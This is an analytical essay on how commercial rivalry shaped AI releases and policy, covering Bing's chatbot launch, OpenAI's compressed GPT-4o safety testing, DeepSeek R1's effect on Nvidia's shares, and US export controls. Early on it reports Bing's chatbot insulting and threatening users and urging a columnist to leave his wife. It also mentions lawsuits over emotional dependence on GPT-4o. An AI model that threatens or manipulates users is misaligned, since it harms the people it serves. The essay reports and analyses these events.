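On February 7, 2023, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The speed of the launch surprised Google, according to Mollman (2023). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the audience that a race was starting and that his company would move fast. In an interview with The Verge, he compared Google to an 800-pound gorilla and said he wanted people to know that Microsoft "made them dance". Bing had a small share of the search market, so Microsoft had little to lose from competition that could lower Google's profits.

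The faults appeared within days. Bing had misstated figures from the clothing company Gap's financial report in the demonstration. In long conversations it insulted and threatened some users, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had in effect found an important weakness by testing the product on the public. It said that very long sessions could confuse the model, and on February 17 it limited each conversation to five turns.

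Competition with Google clearly mattered to Microsoft, but the company's haste began months before ChatGPT existed. In 2022, about ten months before the dispute over Bard, Microsoft ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and degrade critical thinking. Microsoft was more likely motivated by a long-standing wish to take searches from Google than by a fear of falling behind.

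OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board was meant to evaluate models before release. A former OpenAI employee named Campbell later testified that Microsoft put a version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's next model, into Bing in India before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk but worried about the precedent. When another former employee made a similar charge in 2024, Microsoft at first denied it, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes, but it later acknowledged small tests with an early version of the model. This is good evidence that Microsoft skipped a review but poor evidence of why, because a misunderstanding between the two companies about who had to approve a test would look much the same.

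### Baidu and Ernie

The search company Baidu was the first large Chinese firm to respond to ChatGPT with its own chatbot. On March 16, 2023, its chief executive, Robin Li, introduced Ernie Bot with recorded rather than live demonstrations. He admitted it was not perfect and said Baidu was launching it because customers wanted it. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% in Hong Kong that day. They rose by more than that the next day, after some analysts and early users tried the chatbot and found it better than they had feared.

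Investors had treated the recordings as a sign that Ernie did not work. The recordings were only weak evidence of that, since a nervous company might record its demonstration even if its product worked well. A better test came the next day.

Competition led Baidu to announce its chatbot, Ernie, sooner, but the company could not immediately release it to everyone. Chinese regulators published draft rules for such services in April. The final rules took effect in August and required a security assessment for chatbots that could influence public opinion, a safety step that had not existed when ChatGPT came out. Baidu opened Ernie to the general public on August 31, after the government approved it.

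### GPT-4o's testing period

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google and avoid any impression that its rival was pulling ahead, according to people interviewed for *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). Safety staff begged for more time. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not move.

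The step in question was a set of tests under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. They measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and similar weapons, how persuasive it is, and whether it can act autonomously. If a model scores "high" in any category, OpenAI must reduce the risk to "medium" before releasing the model. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that staff had squeezed these tests into one week. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the tests took nine days and that people worked more than 20 hours a day.

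OpenAI rejected the conclusion but accepted some of the facts. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that one week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed in the weeks before and arranged for human testers in several cities. It had also agreed with Murati in April that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company had not cut corners and would allow more time in future. OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

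It is also hard to measure how "compressed" the testing was, because GPT-4o was the framework's first big test and there was no normal schedule to compare it with. Other testing lasted much longer. More than 100 outside testers tried versions of the model between early March and late June, according to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). This testing continued for more than six weeks after the launch, while OpenAI was still holding back some features, including the new voice mode. Two independent research groups, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model only after OpenAI had released its text version.

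It is disputed whether the rush let a problem through. A source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion. OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw. GPT-4o's system card puts the model just inside the "medium" range. Its text was no more persuasive overall than professional writers' work, though it did better in three of twelve comparisons. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without the full results of the later tests.

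Families have since cited the testing period in lawsuits against OpenAI. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleged that Altman had moved the release date forward to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI's reply, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively but does not discuss the testing time. In June 2026 the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleged that Altman had overruled his safety team and cut months of testing to a week. The press accounts from 2024 support the claim that testing took a week, but neither mentions an earlier plan for months of tests.

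Running the same tests for longer might not have prevented the harm these families describe. None of the framework's four categories covered emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI had noticed early users writing to the model as if they had a bond with it, and the model's system card called for further study of the risk. More time could have helped if OpenAI had used it to study that risk, but the framework did not require this.

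The evidence that rivalry set the launch date is fairly strong. Several sources described that motive, and the date fell one day before Google's event. But OpenAI may also have rushed testing habitually. William Saunders, an engineer who resigned in February 2024, before GPT-4o's tests, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates.

Four months later OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model for mathematics and logical reasoning, although some staff thought it wasn't consistent or safe enough. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted to show investors, who were considering putting in as much as $7 billion, that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. The team that makes models safer and more helpful after their main training would normally have finished before the launch, but it was still working on o1 afterward. Two members of the board's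 safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, replied that OpenAI had tested o1 rigorously and released it safely. If the source is right, OpenAI was under race pressure even without a new release from a rival, because its investors wanted to back the leader.

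## DeepSeek R1 and the stock market, January 2025

On January 27, 2025, shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, fell 17%. The fall cut its market value by about $589 billion, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors were reacting to R1, an open-weight model that DeepSeek had released a week earlier, and to a training cost that DeepSeek had published a month earlier.

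### From V3 to the sell-off

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, published its V3 model in late December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave test scores close to those of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and put the training cost at less than $6 million. Investors showed no comparable alarm at the time.

R1, released on January 20, is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem step by step before it answers. DeepSeek built it from V3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the habits that earn a reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, R1 scored 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for OpenAI's o1. It scored slightly higher than o1 on a programming test and much lower on a test of factual knowledge (30% against 47%). The price difference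 was much larger. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) notes that DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

American markets were closed on January 20 for a public holiday and did not sell off over the next four trading days. Interest in DeepSeek grew all week. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on Sunday, January 26.

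Nvidia's shares closed at $118.51 on Monday, down from $142.62, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. The previous record one-day loss, $279 billion in September 2024, was also Nvidia's. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 3.07%, according to TipRanks. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer, whose data-centre businesses depend on Nvidia's chips, each lost at least 8.7%, NBC DFW reported.

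Other technology companies fared much better, as these figures from Taboga show.

| Company or index | Change, January 24–27, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Investors mostly marked down the companies that sell computing equipment. Shares of Amazon and Meta, which were among the largest buyers of AI chips, rose slightly. Investors therefore do not seem to have decided that AI was worth less in general, or that American technology companies had lost to China.

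Nvidia rose by 8.8% on Tuesday, recovering a little over two-fifths of the loss. Small investors had bought its shares at a record rate as the price fell, according to research cited by NBC Los Angeles. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the shares traded above $143 on February 18, higher than before the sell-off three weeks earlier.

### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's engineers estimated their training cost by counting GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and multiplying the total by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The table also includes the later figure for R1.

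| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1, added to V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5.870 million** |

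The V3 report states that this sum excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. The sum also leaves out salaries. Because the $2 is a rental price, the sum does not show what DeepSeek would have had to spend to own the hardware. The company trained V3 on 2,048 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million. Charging only for the hours used is a fair way to cost a single training run, since a developer that owns its chips can use them again for the next model, but it is a poor guide to what a newcomer would need to spend to compete.

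DeepSeek had not published a cost for R1 itself when the shares fell. The figure of $294,000 came out on September 17, 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It covers only the training that turned V3 into R1 and excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Comparing it with the full cost of an American model leaves out 95% of the computing that went into R1.

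On January 28, 2025, analysts at Bank of America called the V3 figure "misleading" because of what it excluded, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That seems harsh, since DeepSeek had listed most of the exclusions next to the figure.

The number of GPU-hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses formulas that predate V3 to estimate the computing it needed, based on its published size and the amount of text it was trained on. The estimate is about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 was cheap to train largely because it is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The estimate does not include what DeepSeek spent on failed experiments, and outside analysts continued to doubt that its full costs were as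 low as people assumed.

### What cheap training meant for chip demand

Investors who sold Nvidia reasoned that developers would buy fewer chips if they could train a strong model with fewer. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor described a fear that spending on AI chips had peaked, according to Gizchina's *NVIDIA Loses $600 Billion as US Reacts to DeepSeek’s Rise*. The article also mentions analysts who thought the fear was overblown and recommended buying the stock.

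The optimists expected cheaper AI to increase the demand for chips. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If the cost of each AI task drops to a tenth, total spending on computing rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. The optimists' prediction therefore depended on how strongly customers would respond to lower prices, and nobody had good data on that in January 2025.

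On the day of the sell-off, Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and an example of test-time scaling, which means using more computing while a model answers (quoted in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, 2025). In February its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that investors had got it wrong (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). Both had an obvious interest in being optimistic, but the point about test-time scaling was sound. A reasoning model writes a long chain of working for each question, so it can be cheap to train and still need many chips once people use it.

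In an essay published on January 29, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, questioned whether DeepSeek's costs were much news. He argued that the cost of training a model of a given ability had been falling steadily, perhaps by a factor of four each year, and that V3 was roughly on that trend. He said DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older, at a good deal less cost, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. He added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He thought R1 reflected a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could build good reasoning models, because the method was new and nobody had yet spent much on it.

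Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei was campaigning for stricter export controls at the time, so he had reasons to play down R1. His claim about the trend can be checked against Stanford University's estimates of other models' training costs, which Taboga quotes. GPT-4 cost about $79 million and came out 21 months before V3. If costs fell fourfold each year, a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $7 million by December 2024, close to the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for a better one. But Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost about $170 million and came out only five months before V3. On the same trend, matching it should have cost about $95 million, 17 times what DeepSeek reported. Much of that difference comes from design, since the Llama model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek's reported cost was therefore close to the trend measured from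 OpenAI's model, but far below the trend measured from the model made by Meta, the leading American developer of open-weight models.

If Amodei was right about the trend, chip buyers had kept ordering more chips through years of falling training costs, and another drop gave them little reason to stop.

### Event studies

An event study measures how much a share's price moves around a news event beyond what the market's movement would predict. If a share usually moves twice as much as the market, it should fall 3% on a day when the market falls 1.5%. If it falls 17% instead, its abnormal return is −14%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days, called the event window, and compare the totals across groups of companies.

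Zhao applied this method to R1 over the six trading days from January 21 to 28, using a prediction that also accounted for company size and share price relative to book value. Zhao sorted American companies by whether their managers had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors in 2023 and 2024. Companies whose managers had mentioned it, excluding AI model developers and their hardware suppliers, gained 1.2% relative to companies whose managers had not. AI model developers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

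Zhao estimates that the 733 companies likely to use AI gained about $200 billion in total, a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. Their advantage did not reverse over the following month and was larger among companies short of money, as one would expect if investors were pricing in cheaper AI. But every company in the study experienced the event in the same week. That week also included President Trump's first days in office and the announcement of Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres, so the estimates may include reactions to other news. Zhao checked whether companies that talked about tariffs showed a similar gain and found that they did not.

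Taboga did not adjust the price changes for other news and warns that they are not estimates of R1's effect. Companies were reporting earnings at the time, which could have made the falls larger or smaller.

Studies of many releases suggest how share prices usually react. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) ranked companies by how closely their share prices tracked worldwide growth in AI use. In the five days around releases by leading developers, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other known influences on returns. The smaller figure is only weakly significant. The most exposed industry was retail, so this result resembles the gain Zhao found for users of AI and provides little evidence about chipmakers. *OpenAI's technological announcements* (Chou, Chen and He) studied Taiwan, whose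 companies make much of the hardware, and found that AI-related shares beat those of similar companies after OpenAI's announcements.

Investors may react differently to open-weight models than to closed ones. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, using a window of 15 trading days on either side of each. The yield on 30-year American government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Björkegren suggests several possible reasons, such as different expectations about economic growth or how much companies will borrow to invest. The results for American technology shares were too imprecise to show whether open releases consistently hurt them. These studies therefore do not show that a typical open release hurts Nvidia. The fall on January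 27 was unusual and has several possible explanations.

### Why the fall came late

When Nvidia's shares fell, the cost figure had been public for a month, and R1's test scores and prices for a week. If markets reacted to public information immediately, the shares should have moved in December or on January 21.

One explanation is that investors were not paying attention. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social network posts, describes immediate interest among machine-learning specialists and a peak in public attention on January 27. But that date was chosen partly because of the sell-off, so the study cannot show that attention came first. Zhao's more useful data on Google searches show interest rising all week and peaking on January 28, a day after the sell-off, which suggests that the falling shares also drew attention to DeepSeek.

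By January 27, investors also no longer had to rely on DeepSeek's own test scores, because outsiders had had a week to download R1, run it and publish what they found. Taboga attributes the market's delayed reaction to this, noting that prices moved after outside analyses and the first adoption figures had circulated. R1 may also have made V3's reported cost more believable, because a company that could nearly match o1 was less likely to have exaggerated its efficiency.

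Some of the delay is harder to defend. The most visible news that weekend was the app's popularity, and an app with millions of new users needs more chips. Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation and should have drawn notice in December. Specialists also had little excuse for missing R1, since the V3 report mentions that DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning.

### Whether the recovery proves a mistake

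Nvidia's return to its old price within three weeks does not prove that the sellers were wrong. They had feared that large technology companies would cut their spending on AI. During those three weeks, the companies shrugged off DeepSeek's success, as The Japan Times put it, so buyers in mid-February knew something that the sellers of January 27 had not known. The conclusion also depends on the date of the comparison. In early April 2025, Nvidia's shares fell below $100 after the United States announced sweeping tariffs. Someone who judged the January sellers by that week's price would have concluded that they had been too optimistic.

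Tuesday's rise of 8.8% is better evidence of a mistake, because little had changed overnight. But investors may have been unsure on Monday and then had a day to think.

Selling Nvidia at $118.51 implied a large change in what investors believed about demand for chips. If efficient training sharply reducing that demand would halve Nvidia's value, and investors had put the chance of this at 20%, a 17% fall implies that they raised it to about 51%. That would be reasonable if the week's news was about four times as likely if demand was going to shrink as if it was going to grow. Evidence of cheaper training is much weaker than that, since both sides of the argument expected training to get cheaper. If shrinking demand would reduce Nvidia's value by 70% rather than half, the chance need only have risen to 41%, but the news would still have to be nearly three times as likely in the bad case.

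R1 did contain some bad news for Nvidia. A Chinese company had nearly matched a leading American reasoning model about four months after OpenAI first previewed it, and was giving its own model away. This threatened the profits that OpenAI and others hoped to spend on chips. Some fall in Nvidia's share price was therefore defensible, but the cost figure, which most reports gave as the reason, could not justify a fall of 17%.

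### Chip demand in 2025 and 2026

Chip spending had not peaked. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. Use of AI grew much faster. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026. Some of that growth came from OpenRouter winning customers, and Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use.

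Taboga interprets this as an example of the Jevons paradox. The figures are consistent with that interpretation but do not prove it, because several things changed at once. Newer models use far more tokens per task, both to reason and to carry out long jobs as autonomous agents. Developers might also have bought even more chips if training had stayed expensive. There is some direct evidence that cheap models attracted new users. Zhao questioned Chinese listed companies on two investor websites in 2025, and of the 925 that replied, 23% said they had already deployed DeepSeek and another 32% said they planned to.

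Investors who worried about competition among AI models had a stronger case than those who worried about chips. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the week R1 came out to 23% in July 2026, although use of those models grew almost fortyfold. In January 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares, so investors who expected cheap rivals to hurt the two companies had no direct way to sell.

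## What governments did after DeepSeek, 2025

On January 27, 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, President Donald Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, thought DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised the administration as much as it had investors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post quoted in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). But when a reporter asked Trump whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no and called cheaper AI "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech.

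Several analysts rejected the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed the American public in 1957. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* points out that the Soviets built Sputnik largely without American technology, whereas DeepSeek used American chips and published its model for competitors to study. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reserves the term for China overtaking the United States. That could happen if Chinese companies put cheap models to better use across the economy, or succeeded with a kind of AI that American companies had neglected. R1 met neither condition, since it used much the same method as OpenAI's o1.

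Even some who doubted the comparison between DeepSeek and Sputnik used it to argue for export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) calls the comparison "arguably hyperbole", because the cost of training a model like GPT-4 had already fallen tenfold. It then argues that the United States should be as firm about chips as it was after Sputnik, when it founded NASA and did not lift export controls on satellite equipment.

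### What R1 proved about export controls

The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In October 2023 it extended the restrictions to the H800, the chip DeepSeek used to train V3. Nvidia then designed the H20, which is slow at training models but good at inference, or running a finished model for users.

Within two weeks of R1's release, people had used it to support opposite conclusions about US export controls. Brookings argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, also thought the controls had failed but wanted stricter ones, including limits on the H20. Warren and Hawley (2025) told Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, that it was "beyond dispute" that DeepSeek was "an export control failure". The leaders of the House Select Committee on China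 (2025) rejected the claim that the controls had failed but also asked for limits on the H20.

The argument that the controls failed, as Brookings makes it, runs as follows:

1. The United States limited China's supply of chips in order to slow its AI.
2. DeepSeek nevertheless built a model close to the best American ones.
3. It managed this because a shortage of chips forced its engineers to work more efficiently.
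4. China will eventually make advanced chips of its own, and will then have both the chips and the efficient methods.

Brookings concludes that the United States should try to outrun China through investment and light regulation instead of trying to trip it up.

The third premise is the doubtful one. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cites reports he could not confirm that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. He guessed that the big American companies had only two or three times as many. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that shortages led DeepSeek to some clever tricks, but notes that nobody would advise OpenAI to give up 90% of its computers to become more inventive. R1 cannot show what DeepSeek would have built if it could have bought any chip it wanted, which is the relevant comparison.

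The opposing argument is that controls work with a delay:

1. DeepSeek trained its models on H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023.
2. A stockpile hides the effect of a ban until the chips age and American companies move to newer ones.
3. Training one good model takes far less computing than running it for hundreds of millions of people.
4. American companies can copy DeepSeek's methods and apply them to many more chips.

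On this view, R1 was to be expected 15 months after the rules tightened. Ball (2025) argues in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* that the controls were always unlikely to stop a single company from reaching a particular test score, and that their real purpose is to limit how widely China can use AI. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, made a similar point on a Just Security podcast, noting that DeepSeek had briefly stopped accepting new users without a Chinese phone number. He took this as a sign that the company was short of chips, while DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks. Before R1 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

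Supporters of the delay argument need to say when they expect the controls to take effect. Otherwise, they can explain away any Chinese success by saying that the controls have not taken effect yet. *What DeepSeek's breakthrough says (and doesn't say) about the 'AI race'* (Thibaut, 2025) reports that researchers expected the real impact in a couple of years, when Chinese data centres would need new chips. Amodei, who was campaigning for stricter controls, gave 2026–2027 as the period when the most advanced models would require millions of chips.

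R1 was weak evidence about whether export controls on chips work. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the controls do not work and that they work with a delay. A strong Chinese model in January 2025 might have been 90% likely if the controls do not work, and 70% likely if they work with a delay, since the chips were already in China. Seeing R1 should then raise the reader's belief that the controls do not work from 50% to about 56%.

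Better evidence would include dated records of DeepSeek's chip purchases. If they showed many H100s, which the United States had never allowed China to buy, that would point to smuggling and poor enforcement. Over several years, Chinese companies should fall further behind or have to ration access to their models if the delay argument is right, but catch up even with effective controls if the Brookings argument is right. Researchers could test whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient by checking how quickly companies with plenty of chips cut their costs over the same period.

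### Bans on DeepSeek and Hawley's bill

Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices on January 31, and Australia banned it from federal government systems a few days later. These decisions followed from R1, because few officials had the app before it became popular. Governments could also copy their earlier bans on TikTok. The main worry was about data, since DeepSeek's privacy policy states that it stores users' information on servers in China, which the House committee noted in its letter.

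Such bans were easy to impose, and the case for them did not depend on how good R1 was, so they were not an overreaction to its capabilities. They also did little to restrict the model itself, which anyone could run on their own computers without sending data to China. The House committee wanted to go further by barring federal agencies from buying any system based on a Chinese model, except for intelligence and research purposes. Americans again argued over a wider ban in 2026, after the release of Kimi K3.

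On January 29, Hawley proposed a far broader measure, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. His office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) presents the bill as coming after DeepSeek had "sparked international concern", but the bill itself does not mention DeepSeek. It would have banned trade in AI technology with China in both directions, along with most joint research, and companies that broke the research ban could have been fined up to $100 million. TechInformed (2025) warned that individuals who downloaded R1 could go to prison for up to 20 years.

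Senator Josh Hawley introduced his 21-page bill two days after the market fell, so his staff may have started on it earlier. The bill was broader than R1 could justify. It covered any technology that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities and had no exception for safety research. Under it, an American who downloaded R1 to test its safeguards, or who told a Chinese university about a dangerous flaw, might have broken the law. Congress did not pass the bill in 2025.

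### Nvidia's H20 chip

Officials had considered restricting the H20 before R1. Heim told Reuters, in a report carried by Arab News, that senior officials had discussed it for more than half a year. "DeepSeek highlights it," he said. *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025) reports that some of President Biden's security advisers wanted to restrict Nvidia's China chips before leaving office, but his commerce secretary declined.

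Over the following year the government changed course several times and gave a different reason each time.

| Date | Decision | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | China might use the chips in a supercomputer |
| July 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that it will grant licences | Sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and help in trade talks |
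| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200, a stronger chip | Huawei already offers systems with similar performance |

The April rule surprised people who thought Trump had dropped the idea. On the same day, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that the planned limits were off after Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's club. Nvidia (2025) said the rule cost it $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

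The government's supercomputer explanation, as Nvidia reported it, did not mention DeepSeek, but there were indirect links. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, note that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered more H20s because of demand for DeepSeek's models. They also quote a Washington think tank, which argued that the computer DeepSeek used to train V3 probably already broke the supercomputer rules. R1 gave the government a sound reason to reconsider the H20, because reasoning models need a lot of inference. The idea was older than R1, though R1 may have helped it along. The House committee's case was less careful. Its letter said that R1 "made extensive use" of H20s, although DeepSeek's own report on V3 describes training on H800s.

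The July decision had little to do with R1. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* attributes it to Nvidia's lobbying and to China's restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Officials said for the first time that they had always meant to use the April rule as leverage in negotiations. Lutnick linked the change to rare earths, although the treasury secretary had told the Senate there would be no such exchange.

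Lutnick's statements show how far the policy moved. At his confirmation hearing in January he said of DeepSeek, "They stole things, they broke in," according to The Washington Times (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025) reported that he also told China to "stop using our tools to compete with us". In a July interview quoted by Quartz, he said the United States should sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". By then, officials were treating chip sales as part of the trade negotiations with China.

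The December decision again relied on a claim about a Chinese rival. Trump judged the sale less risky because Huawei was already close, according to a source in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). In a letter published by the Office of Representative Amo (2026), members of Congress who opposed the sale replied that, because of export controls, China could not make the advanced chips its AI industry needed. Both sides could be right about the facts if Huawei's chips were good but scarce, and then the number of chips Huawei could make would matter more than the quality of its best one.

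### Paris, London and Brussels

France had planned the Paris AI summit of February 10–11 well before R1 was released. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and the United States refused to sign the final statement, which called for open, ethical and safe AI. Vance also warned about cheap technology from authoritarian countries. His examples were security cameras and mobile networks, though some listeners may have taken him to mean DeepSeek. Britain did not sign either, saying that the statement lacked practical detail and did not deal adequately with national security. Neither government gave R1 as a reason for not signing.

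On February 14 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. There is no documented link between the renaming and R1. The change narrowed the institute's official remit, but it continued to test models, including Kimi K3, for dangerous abilities.

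European leaders also announced investments at the summit. President Emmanuel Macron presented €109 billion of mostly private projects in France, and the European Commission set out to raise €200 billion across the EU. Macron compared the French plans to Stargate, the American data-centre project. Investors could hardly have arranged deals of that size in the two weeks since the market fell. R1 could have been used to argue for either more spending or less, because it suggested that latecomers could compete but might need fewer chips to do so.

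### The race argument against regulation

Trump made his biggest cut to federal AI safety rules on January 20, the day DeepSeek released R1. He rescinded a Biden order that, among other things, had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He had promised this during his campaign, so R1 cannot have caused it. But a week later his AI adviser, David Sacks, used R1 to justify the decision. He wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right, because the order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would restrict its own.

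On January 23, before the market fell, Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. They published it in July under the title "Winning the Race". The plan treated regulation mainly as an obstacle and suggested that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. It also backed American open-weight models, a choice R1 may have partly influenced. Ball had argued in January that Meta was the only leading American company that could answer China's open-weight models. He later joined the White House and helped draft the plan.

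Ball had also used R1 to warn about state laws. Analysts expected up to 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, and Ball argued that a patchwork of vague rules could cost the United States its lead. In May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation to a budget bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Representative Brett Guthrie said that state laws could "jeopardize our technological leadership". Senator Ted Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that losing the race would leave China economically dominant for a generation. Both men cited competition with China but not DeepSeek, and the complaint about state laws predated R1. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

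The race argument holds only if four things are true: China is close behind, the rules slow American developers, the delay is long enough for them to lose their lead, and losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules would prevent. R1 was evidence for only the first. Many of the state bills that worried Ball dealt with discrimination by companies that use AI in decisions such as hiring. Those bills might have imposed real costs, but it is hard to see how they would have delayed the training of a new model by months.

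Supporters of the argument rarely put a number on the delay. At a Senate hearing in May, Cruz asked four witnesses what would happen if the country adopted "an EU-style heavy-handed regulatory approach", and all four agreed that it would be disastrous, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. The question was leading and did not cover lighter rules, such as a duty to test. DeepSeek also worked under regulation, because China had required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023. Those rules were largely about political content, so they are weak evidence of how much American rules would slow development, but DeepSeek was still able to produce R1 under them.

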